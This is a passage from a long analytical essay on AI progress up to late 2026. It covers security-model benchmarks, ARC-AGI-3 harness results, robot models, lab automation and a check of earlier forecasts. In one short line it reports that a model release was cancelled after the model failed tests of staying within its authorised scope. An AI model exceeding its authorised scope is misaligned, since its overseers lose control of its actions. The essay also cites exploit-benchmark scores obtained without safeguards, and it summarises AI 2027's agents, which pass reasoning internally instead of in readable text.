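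Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber, from 5 November, as GPT-6 Astra with training for security work: finding weaknesses in software, checking whether an attacker could use them, and helping to repair them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it found 40.3 per cent of the weaknesses on a test of breaking into websites, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber also completed 95 per cent of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra completed none, but only because it refused them all, so this second comparison is much less informative.

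ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, allows a comparison across two generations.

| Generation | General model, without production safeguards | Version trained for security |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3 per cent | 32.1 per cent |
| GPT-6 | 42.4 per cent | 48.5 per cent |

The extra training helped in both generations, by 1.8 and 6.1 points. But GPT-6 Astra beat the security version of the previous generation by about 10 points, as o3 had beaten o1-ioi in programming. The scores come from separate OpenAI announcements, and the test conditions may have differed slightly. The results suggest that specialised training remains useful as long as a company repeats it on each new broad model.

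### The boundary problem in one test

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The same trained network achieved a best score of 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other.

The lower score came from the standard harness, where the model has only its own notes and may have to work out again why it was heading for a particular door. The higher score came from the harness with OpenAI's context management, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize repeated the test with different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

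| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| Extra high | 59.3 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| High | 54.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| Low | 17.5 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| None | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness and by only about 3 with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run cost $18,817, against $26,098 for the standard harness. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

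Astra is one broad model in both tests, counted by trained networks. The adapter also differs from a tool like AlphaFold because it adds no knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and OpenAI says the changed settings do not specifically target this benchmark. For a person, the standard conditions would mean forgetting their reasoning after every move and relying on their notes. Hendrycks and colleagues might still consider the adapter a workaround for poor memory, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

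The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so its score is better for comparing models. The adapter is closer to how customers use Astra, so its score better indicates what a deployed agent could do. Many news reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still an eightfold improvement. Both systems were tested on games with fixed rules and a definite goal, which most research lacks.

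### The uneven profile

GPT-6 Astra's scores in OpenAI's September results range from nearly perfect to well under half. The table also includes scores for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's leading public model at the time, where OpenAI reported them.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6 per cent | 87.8 per cent |
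| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96.0 per cent | 93.7 per cent |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate desktop programs, with credit for partial success | 72.6 per cent | Not reported |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Do scientific work by typing computer commands | 64.6 per cent | 52.6 per cent |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional assignments | 59.3 per cent | Not reported |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many fields | 57.2 per cent | 65.0 per cent |
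| GeneBench Pro | Solve genetics problems | 37.1 per cent | Not reported |

Astra was far ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it on expert questions, so even two leading broad models have different weaknesses. In OpenAI's own table, Fable 5.1 also led Astra 65.7 to 61.2 on the version of Artificial Analysis' broad index then in use.

These percentages come from tests of different difficulty, so they can't be compared directly. Astra's 57 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam is weak only compared with its results in mathematics, because no single person could answer expert questions in so many subjects. Some of the exam's official answers are also wrong, so a perfect model might not score 100 per cent. Computer use is a better example of uneven ability, since office workers operate several programs every day but few could solve one FrontierMath problem.

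That gap may be closing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* gives Fable 5.2's score on OSWorld 2.1 as 89.3 per cent. Anthropic ran that test itself, and Astra's 72.6 per cent was on version 2.0, a different test, so the difference between the scores may overstate or understate the progress. Models have more room to improve on new coding tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 per cent.

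Skills also don't all improve together. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at science but no better on the firm's index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower on that index than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left important facts out of its answers to questions about code. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, was 59 per cent at maximum effort. In a long research project, a confident guess early on could waste all the work that follows.

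### Whether general, specialised or unreleased systems did best

General models scored highest in mathematics and science. GPT-6 Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the best earlier bound of 240. Adapted versions of general models got the best results in law and security.

The top systems often score too closely to rank with confidence. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 9 points on Terminal-Bench Science, which would put it at about 73.6 per cent. Anthropic reported 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. In Artificial Analysis' tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

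Some of the strongest abilities are not available to customers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, another test of attacks on software, without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Riley reports, it fell short in tests of staying within its authorised scope. That model was also general, so its absence from the market isn't evidence that specialised systems are secretly ahead.

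General models tend to leave precise numerical predictions to specialised networks, but biology may be an exception. Business Today reports that Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 of 34 virus protein shells. If it did so without a program such as AlphaFold, a broad model has begun to do what only specialised predictors could do before. Otherwise, a composite system produced the result.

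### What products can show about the first transformative system

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are sold commercially, and they show that one broad model can do high-level work in mathematics, law, programming and several sciences at a price customers will pay.

Drawing conclusions from what companies don't sell is riskier. None of the main models in the modality table produces three-dimensional protein structures directly. This might be because a broad model learns the task badly, or because few customers would pay for it in a chatbot when AlphaFold already exists. A company that wanted to automate biology might choose to add this ability.

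Demand also affects what a model learns. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the conventions of slides and spreadsheets in law, sales and finance, which matter to paying customers but would do little to speed up science. Cost also affects which models people use. Anthropic still recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the model for everyday work, and Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. The most widely used system may therefore not be the most capable one, or the one a laboratory would choose for a difficult experiment.

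An AI company could also use a model for its own research before selling it, so the first transformative system might not be a product when it starts to matter. Outsiders would learn more about its likely form if companies published results with and without each component, as ARC Prize did for the two harnesses. For Mythos 5.2, that would mean repeating the predictions for the 34 virus shells with every specialised structure predictor switched off.

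## Evidence on robots and laboratory work

AI systems have so far developed physical skills later than mental ones. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's newest robot model closed a ziplock bag in only 40 per cent of attempts. Robots are improving quickly, however, and laboratories can also use people or single-purpose machines for physical work.

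### Moravec's paradox

In the late 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and other computer scientists noticed that computers did well on intelligence tests but failed at things small children find easy. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Fortune (2025) reports that speakers at an AI conference described the same pattern in current humanoid robots, which can do backflips but often struggle with stairs or a glass of water.

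Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use these abilities without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

For today's systems, the available data probably explain more. People write down proofs and programs, but hardly anyone records how firmly to hold a wet glass. The backflip fits this explanation too, because it depends mostly on the robot's own body. Engineers can simulate that body accurately, so the robot can practise millions of times in software. Picking up an unfamiliar glass depends on the glass's weight and its friction with the table, which are harder to simulate.

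Experts can still misjudge which tasks will be hard for robots. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of household challenges, which he thought would require more than cameras and simple grippers. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did almost all of them within three months, without force sensing. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" such robots. The company had fine-tuned its model for the challenges. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), it acknowledged that the paradox persists, since language models can solve Olympiad problems but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

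Michael Posa, a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025) that robots could not match a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between abstract AI and robots was widening. This is compatible with Holson's surprise, because robots can improve faster than a specialist expects while language models improve faster still.

### The shortage of robot data

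Meta trained its language model Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 750 million hours to read that much text. That same year, Physical Intelligence trained π0, its first general robot model, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In 2025 the company Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours, about 1/2,800 of the reading time.

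The ratio is only a rough guide, because an hour of reading and an hour of robot video don't contain the same amount of useful information. But the text already existed, while robot data has to be recorded in real time. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record 5.8 million hours a year, so reaching 750 million hours would take them almost 130 years.

Developers therefore look for substitutes. Google used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated attempts from scenes recorded by real cameras, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Google also trained on 5,000 hours of touch data that several kinds of robot can share. Other teams add videos of people doing housework or recordings of robots failing.

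Better learning methods would reduce robots' need for data. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who can adjust after one mistake (XYZ.pl, *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*).

### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model, which already connects pictures with words, and learns to output movements through further training. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe Physical Intelligence's version, which has about 5 billion weights. If someone asks a two-armed robot to clean the kitchen, the system can work like this:

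1. A planning model looks at the scene and chooses the next small job, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the cameras should see a few seconds later, for example a gripper on the fridge handle. It makes a new picture when the job changes, or after four seconds.
3. Software turns up to four camera views, some earlier frames, the positions of the robot's joints, the instructions and the target pictures into tokens.
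4. A network with 4 billion weights, based on Google's Gemma 3, processes the tokens together and so relates the words "fridge door" to the right part of the image.
5. A smaller network, the *action expert*, starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into the next 50 movements, using the larger network's internal results.
6. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements before switching to a new set based on newer images.

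Most of Physical Intelligence's robots make 50 movements a second, so each set of 50 movements covers one second, and the robot uses the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of it. Starting from random numbers helps because there are often several good ways to move. For example, a robot can reach around a bottle on the left or the right, but if it followed the average of the two paths, it would knock the bottle over.

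Each movement specifies a target position for every joint, and a simple controller converts this into force:

force = *k*₁ × (target position − actual position) − *k*₂ × (speed of the joint).

The first term pushes the joint towards its target, and the second slows it so that it doesn't overshoot. Engineers choose *k*₁ and *k*₂ for each robot. The controller is decades-old technology and contains no AI.

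During training, the model learns to make the recorded movements more probable. The goal is to maximise the average of

log *p*(movements | recent observations, prompt),

which is the same quantity that a language model maximises for its next token. A model trained this way on clumsy recordings would normally learn to be clumsy. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled their recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. Without these labels, the model did worse on every task in the comparison.

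### Slow planners and fast controllers

A robot that moves 50 times a second needs a command every 20 milliseconds. If a large reasoning model takes two seconds to compute an action, the robot needs 100 commands in that time. A small network can produce commands fast enough, but it stores less knowledge and cannot reason at length.

Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a robot sorting rubbish by local rules. The robot must look up the rules, work out which bin each item belongs in, and then move the items. The company used a reasoning model for the first two steps and a vision-language-action model for the movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), by Google's robotics head, describes the same division in the version released in July 2026. The reasoning model monitors the room, sends instructions to the action model and tries again if a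 step fails.

The planner also has to detect when a step is finished. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that Google's reasoning model correctly identified the moment to stop an action in 91.3 per cent of cases, with an average error of about one second. When classifying a task's progress into one of five bands, the model was right only 57.4 per cent of the time. A one-second error hardly matters when a robot is tidying a room, but it is too large for tasks such as catching a falling glass.

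Judged by the number of trained networks, these robots are composite systems, because they pair a planner with a controller. Even π0.7, which its developers present as one generalist model, can use a separate planner and image generator. But most of the parts began as broad vision-language or image models and became specialised through further training, as Drexler expected in his 2023 revision.

### Transfer between robots

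If each new robot body needed its own huge dataset, a broad robot model would have little advantage over specialised ones. The Open X-Embodiment Collaboration (2023) tested whether data from other robots helps by pooling over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a small model trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50 per cent more often, on average, than the methods each laboratory had developed for its own robot.

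The collaboration also asked one of Google's robots to perform skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. A model with 55 billion weights succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time when trained on the pooled data and 27.3 per cent when trained without the other robots' data. When the researchers removed only the recordings that contained the skills, success fell to 42.8 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from that one robot's recordings.

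The benefit of pooled data also depended on the model's size. On robots that already had a lot of data, pooling helped the large model but not the small one. Aghajanyan and colleagues found a similar effect when they combined speech with text.

By 2026, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model could fold a T-shirt with a pair of industrial arms, although its training data had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. The arms were longer and heavier than most in the training data and stood at the sides of the table, so copying the usual movements would not have worked. The company says π0.7 did as well as expert operators who controlled the arms remotely and were trying the task on them for the first time. This is an impressive result for transfer, but matching a person folding the shirt by hand would be much harder.

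Google reports that its smaller model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. A company that buys an unusual robot could collect that many in a day or two. These results come from the developers' own tests on two-armed robots.

### Success rates and speed

Google's tests of Gemini Robotics 2, which Innovation Post reports in detail, show how much success depends on the task.

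| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3 per cent |
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7 per cent |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92 per cent |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36 per cent |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44 per cent |
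| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Use a dustpan | 32 per cent |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2 per cent |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6 per cent |

The two light-bulb tasks probably differ because a bulb that is already in its socket only has to turn, while a new one has to meet the thread at the right angle.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, from serving food to using a pipette, and reports success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than the previous version's, depending on the task. These gains are relative, so doubling the 32 per cent success rate with the dustpan would bring it only to 64 per cent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity" but gives no data for this.

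The most useful result comes from two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 humanoids took loose parts from containers and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96 per cent of the time after several weeks of further training for this work, so the result is for a broad model adapted to one job. One attempt in 25 still failed, which is a lot on a production line. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports Rao's view that eliminating the remaining failures will be difficult. Parada added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. If she is right, the first robots reliable enough for laboratories may be specialised versions of broad models.

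There is much less evidence about speed. Google says the new version finishes tasks 20 to 30 per cent faster than the old one, but has not published a comparison with human workers. Rao said in July that robots were slow because they had to stop to plan their next movements, which people choose by intuition.

Robots have become better at working in unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.7 on sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, and it did much better than the company's earlier models. It could also follow instructions that contradicted its training, such as putting the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the dish tray. On difficult jobs such as making espresso, π0.7 matched versions of an earlier model that the company had trained separately for each job. It had learned partly from recordings of those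 specialised versions, much as Gato had learned from other specialists.

Tests outside the leading companies give lower figures, but they use older or smaller models. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model from April 2025, had an average success rate of 24 per cent on simulated tasks it had not trained on. On tasks it had trained on, its success rate ranged from 100 per cent for taking meat off a grill to zero for putting a square ring on a peg. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) introduces a low-cost, reproducible test that uses real robots in a box with controlled lighting. On this test, ACT, a small network from 2023, succeeded in 18 per cent of familiar trials and 8 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

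Training on many robots before fine-tuning seems to help most when conditions change. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model trained this way scored 92.5 per cent on short, familiar tasks, compared with 77.5 per cent for a vision-language model fine-tuned directly. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, the scores were 82.5 and 47.5 per cent, with credit for partial success. The team made only ten attempts at each task, and nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 60 to 98 per cent.

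### Planning and running experiments

Laboratories can avoid much of the difficulty of robotics by changing the room to suit the robot. An automated laboratory keeps standard containers in known positions, so a robot arm can repeat the same movement thousands of times without having to recognise unfamiliar objects. Such equipment existed long before language models. A general model adds the ability to decide which experiment to run and to write the equipment's instructions.

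*Autonomous Chemical Research with Large Language Models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built around GPT-4 that searched for information, planned chemical reactions and wrote code for the laboratory equipment that carried them out. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that a laboratory for making inorganic powders made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots had done the physical work, but other chemists disputed how many of the products were new and whether the software had identified them correctly.

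In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project in which GPT-5 designed about 36,000 chemical mixtures for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. People still prepared materials and supervised the equipment. The companies ran the project themselves and chose a problem with a clear numerical score, which suits both automated equipment and a language model.

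In these laboratory systems, a broad model plans the experiments and machines each do a narrow physical job. The systems don't need a humanoid robot, but they can only run experiments that fit their equipment. A robot that could use an ordinary pipette and open an ordinary fridge would let AI work in many more laboratories. Google has included a pipette task in its tests, but a chemist would need to know how often the robot measures the right amount over a whole day.

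### A trial with novices

A language model could also carry out laboratory work by guiding a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how well this works in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Each participant worked on a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

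Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models for novices, but not a moderate one.

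When an AI model advises someone instead of doing the work itself, its knowledge has to pass through that person. A novice may not know which details to mention, and may not notice a problem until the result fails days later. The model cannot feel that a lid is loose, and it can see a trembling hand only if someone points a camera at it. Suppose the advice for a step is right 80 per cent of the time and a novice carries out good advice correctly 30 per cent of the time. The step then succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Perfect advice would raise this to only 30 per cent, while a trained technician who carried out the original good advice correctly 90 per cent of the time would succeed 72 per cent of the time.

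The trial is therefore weak evidence about AI in a professional laboratory, where technicians already have manual skills. It also used models from mid-2025. Later models reason better and can process video, which might help them detect a novice's mistakes, although better advice alone would not improve the novice's dexterity.

### LeCun's case for world models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models cannot truly understand the physical world. In 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because no text explains this. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* replies that within months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, and that GPT-4 could do so easily.

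That reply defeats the example but not the whole argument. A model can say that the object will move without being able to predict how far a full cup will slide, which a robot carrying a tray needs to know. LeCun also compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, that comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

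roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, but LeCun thinks this repetition makes it possible to learn how the world works.

His alternative is a *world model*, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. He thinks it should not predict every pixel, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and don't matter. One network instead turns each image into a short list of numbers, *s*, and another predicts how the list will change:

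*s*(next) ≈ *P*(*s*, action).

To plan, the system compares many possible sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted final list is closest to the list for a picture of the goal.

Meta tested this design in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The model learned from over a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, and Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. This supports LeCun's claim that video can replace a lot of robot data. However, the system took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and its tasks were much simpler than folding laundry.

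π0.7 borrows from both sides. Its image generator is a world model in the sense that it predicts what the robot should soon see, and these pictures helped the robot follow unusual instructions such as finding "an object I would use to eat soup". But it draws complete pictures, which LeCun considers wasteful, and the robot's main network grew out of a vision-language model. Google's use of Gemini 4 Argon to simulate robot tasks likewise suggests that a broad model trained on text and images can learn enough about physical scenes to be useful. Wu and colleagues' finding that multimodal training improved spatial puzzles posed in words points the same way.

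LeCun was probably right that text alone is a poor source of physical skill, since all the leading robot models also learn from images and recorded movements. The evidence is against his stronger claim that developers must abandon language models to make progress in robotics. A design like his might still learn from much less experience, which would matter a great deal while robot data are scarce.

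### Transformation without hands

An AI without a body could plan experiments, hire technicians, book time in automated laboratories and design better robots. Whether this would be enough depends partly on how much of research is physical. Suppose desk work takes 60 per cent of a project's time and physical work takes the other 40. By Amdahl's law, making the desk work instantaneous would make the project 2.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the physical work would also have to go four times as fast, perhaps by running more experiments at once in more laboratories.

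The AI might also reduce the amount of physical work. If better predictions let a chemist test 20 compounds instead of 200, the project needs far less bench time, even if each test takes as long as before.

80,000 Hours describes the stronger objection that mental work alone may not be very useful even in science, because people make many innovations while doing practical work throughout the economy. If so, an AI would need robots in factories, farms and hospitals before it could transform much. This is plausible for manufacturing, where engineers discover problems by running the production line, but less convincing for work done on computers, such as mathematics and AI research. The same article suggests that automated AI research could also produce breakthroughs in robotics, in which case the lack of robots would be temporary. Someone would still have to build the robots and collect data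 with them.

Until then, people would do most of the physical work. The world already has millions of trained technicians, and an AI could start directing them much sooner than a company could manufacture a comparable number of robots. Neither technicians nor robots would speed up an experiment that is inherently slow, such as a test of how a battery ages over six months.

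## Written forecasts and scenarios, checked against events

In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt described the model he expected to exist in 2030. His essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?* makes separate predictions about skills, kinds of data and physical abilities, and gives probabilities for some of them, so readers can check each one. Most later forecasts focus on dates and are vaguer about the form AI systems will take.

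### Steinhardt's GPT-2030

Steinhardt thought that people usually forecast by taking the best current system and adding improvements that feel reasonable, which makes them underestimate a fast-moving field. He instead measured past rates of progress and extended them. For example, he expected training the leading model of 2030 to take about 10²⁸ operations, 33,000 times as many as GPT-3 took. The same computing power could then run enough copies of the model to do about 1.8 million years of work at human speed.

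He predicted that this model would be superhuman at programming, hacking, mathematics and recalling facts. His test for mathematics was easier than "superhuman" suggests. He gave a 50 per cent chance that the model would prove more of five randomly chosen theorems from a combinatorics journal than the median member of a university mathematics department, and do so faster. In machine learning, he expected it to run experiments and write up the results while people chose the direction.

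The model would start from text, images, video and speech, and Steinhardt expected developers to add data that people cannot read directly, such as molecular structures, network traffic and astronomical images. He had two reasons:

- Customers would pay for it. A biologist who works with proteins would like a model that can explain a structure in words and edit it on request, and the same goes for engineering drawings or any other data that a large industry depends on.
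- Developers were running out of text. Telescopes would soon produce exabytes of data a day (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes), and gene sequencing already produced about a tenth of an exabyte.

A model trained this way might understand stars and genes much better than people do and still struggle with simple physical tasks. Steinhardt expected physical skill to come later because robot data is expensive and evolution has made people good at movement. He gave a 40 per cent chance that a general model in 2030 could assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari by itself.

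### The score so far

Whether Steinhardt was right about coding depends on the task. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with cheap, easy checks than on METR's own tasks. On ordinary work inside AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on ordinary work.

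Models have found security weaknesses that matter in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* (2026) that a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. People were involved, so this doesn't prove that a model alone beats the best human hackers.

| Claim about 2030 | Score in November 2026 | Evidence |
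|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coding | Partly met | An OpenAI model beat all the finalists at AtCoder, but over half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed human help |
| Superhuman hacking | Partly met | GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench without safeguards; GPT-6 Cyber found only 40.3 per cent of the weaknesses in a test on websites |
| Better than most mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Met, though nobody has run his exact test | GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4 and helped to improve a bound on gaps between primes |
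| Superhuman recall of facts | Partly met | Models cover more subjects than any person, but GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 per cent |
| Runs machine-learning experiments under human direction | Met, by OpenAI's own account | The "automated research intern" of September 2026 |
| Trained on molecular data | Partly met | Intern-S1-Pro learned from protein sequences; the main commercial models don't list them as an input |
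| Trained on network traffic | Not yet due | None of the main models compared earlier lists it |
| General model that can assemble the model car (40 per cent) | Not yet due | Gemini Robotics 2 screwed in a light bulb in 36 per cent of attempts |

Steinhardt did best on work that computers can check, where most of his claims came true or nearly true about four years early. He was also right that one broad model would be much better at some tasks than others. His claims about data have fared worse. He gave two reasons for developers to train models on more kinds of data, but developers have found another way to meet each need. A general model can explain a protein to a biologist by calling AlphaFold as a tool, without being trained on protein structures. And developers short of text found that they could generate training data by having models attempt problems with checkable answers. Broader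 training could still happen by 2030, but these alternatives make it less urgent.

The 40 per cent forecast will be hard to judge even when the deadline comes. A common measure of a forecast's error, the Brier score, is

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Steinhardt will score 0.36 if a general model can build the car and 0.16 if none can. Someone who had said 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way. One such result can't show whether he understood robotics well.

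A critic of the essay replied that transformers learn shortcuts instead of general methods, so more data and computing power would not make them superhuman. The critic also expected extra modalities to let models do more kinds of task without making them better at the old ones. The results in mathematics are strong evidence against the first objection, although developers changed their training methods as well as adding computing power. The prediction about modalities has held up better, since the experiments described earlier found that training on images hardly changed average scores on text.

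Another reader pointed out that if the 2030 model would greatly speed up AI research, the 2027 model should already speed it up substantially, so the abilities Steinhardt described would arrive before 2030.

### Karnofsky's process

In 2021 Karnofsky centred his forecast on automated research. He used the name PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He thought such AI would transform the world even if it was narrower than AGI. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2060.

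The word "process" could mean one broad model or many specialised ones, and so could his definition of transformative AI. Either design for the drug laboratory would qualify if the research went ahead without waiting for human scientists.

Karnofsky's forecast therefore does not depend on which kind of system is built, but it also does not help developers choose between designs. Observers can check it by measuring how much research still depends on people. By that measure, the automation of research is incomplete, because although AI agents now run many experiments on computers, people still set most of the priorities at AI companies and do much of the physical work in other sciences.

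### The agents in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is much more specific. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models help to build their successors.

| Date in the scenario | Model | What it can do | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Many things, and especially AI research; quick at well-defined coding, poor at long tasks | 1.5 times |
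| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Research engineering almost as well as the top human experts; judges what to study about as well as a scientist at the company's 25th percentile | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | All coding, better and faster than the best engineer | 4 times, then 10 times by June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | AI research, better than any human | 50 times |

Superintelligence follows in December 2027. All these agents are broad models that are much stronger in some areas than others, and they are trained similarly to Cotra's "Alex". OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on video games, coding and research problems, and pays people about $4 billion a year to record themselves doing long tasks on computers.

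Agent-3 also departs from the ordinary transformer. Today's language models mostly carry their reasoning forward by writing tokens and reading them back. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). Agent-3 instead passes thousands of numbers from its later layers back to its early ones, which could transmit more than 1,000 times as much information. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed that this method would become worthwhile by April 2027. They thought AI could automate AI research even if it still reasoned in ordinary English.

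#### Copies and specialists

In the scenario AI 2027, many copies of one model do the work. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. By June the copies are organised like a company within OpenBrain, with divisions and managers. Staff later use "Agent-4" to mean the whole group of 300,000 copies.

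In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that each superhuman coder is a harness containing the equivalent of about eight copies of Agent-3. (The figures in the main text imply four.) They add that these may be smaller or specialised models to which Agent-3 delegates parts of the job. The scenario therefore leaves open whether the first automated coder is a group of identical copies or a broad model directing specialists. It does assume that a broad model comes first and that cheaper models derive from it. OpenBrain's Agent-1-mini, for instance, costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to fine-tune for particular uses.

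#### Robots

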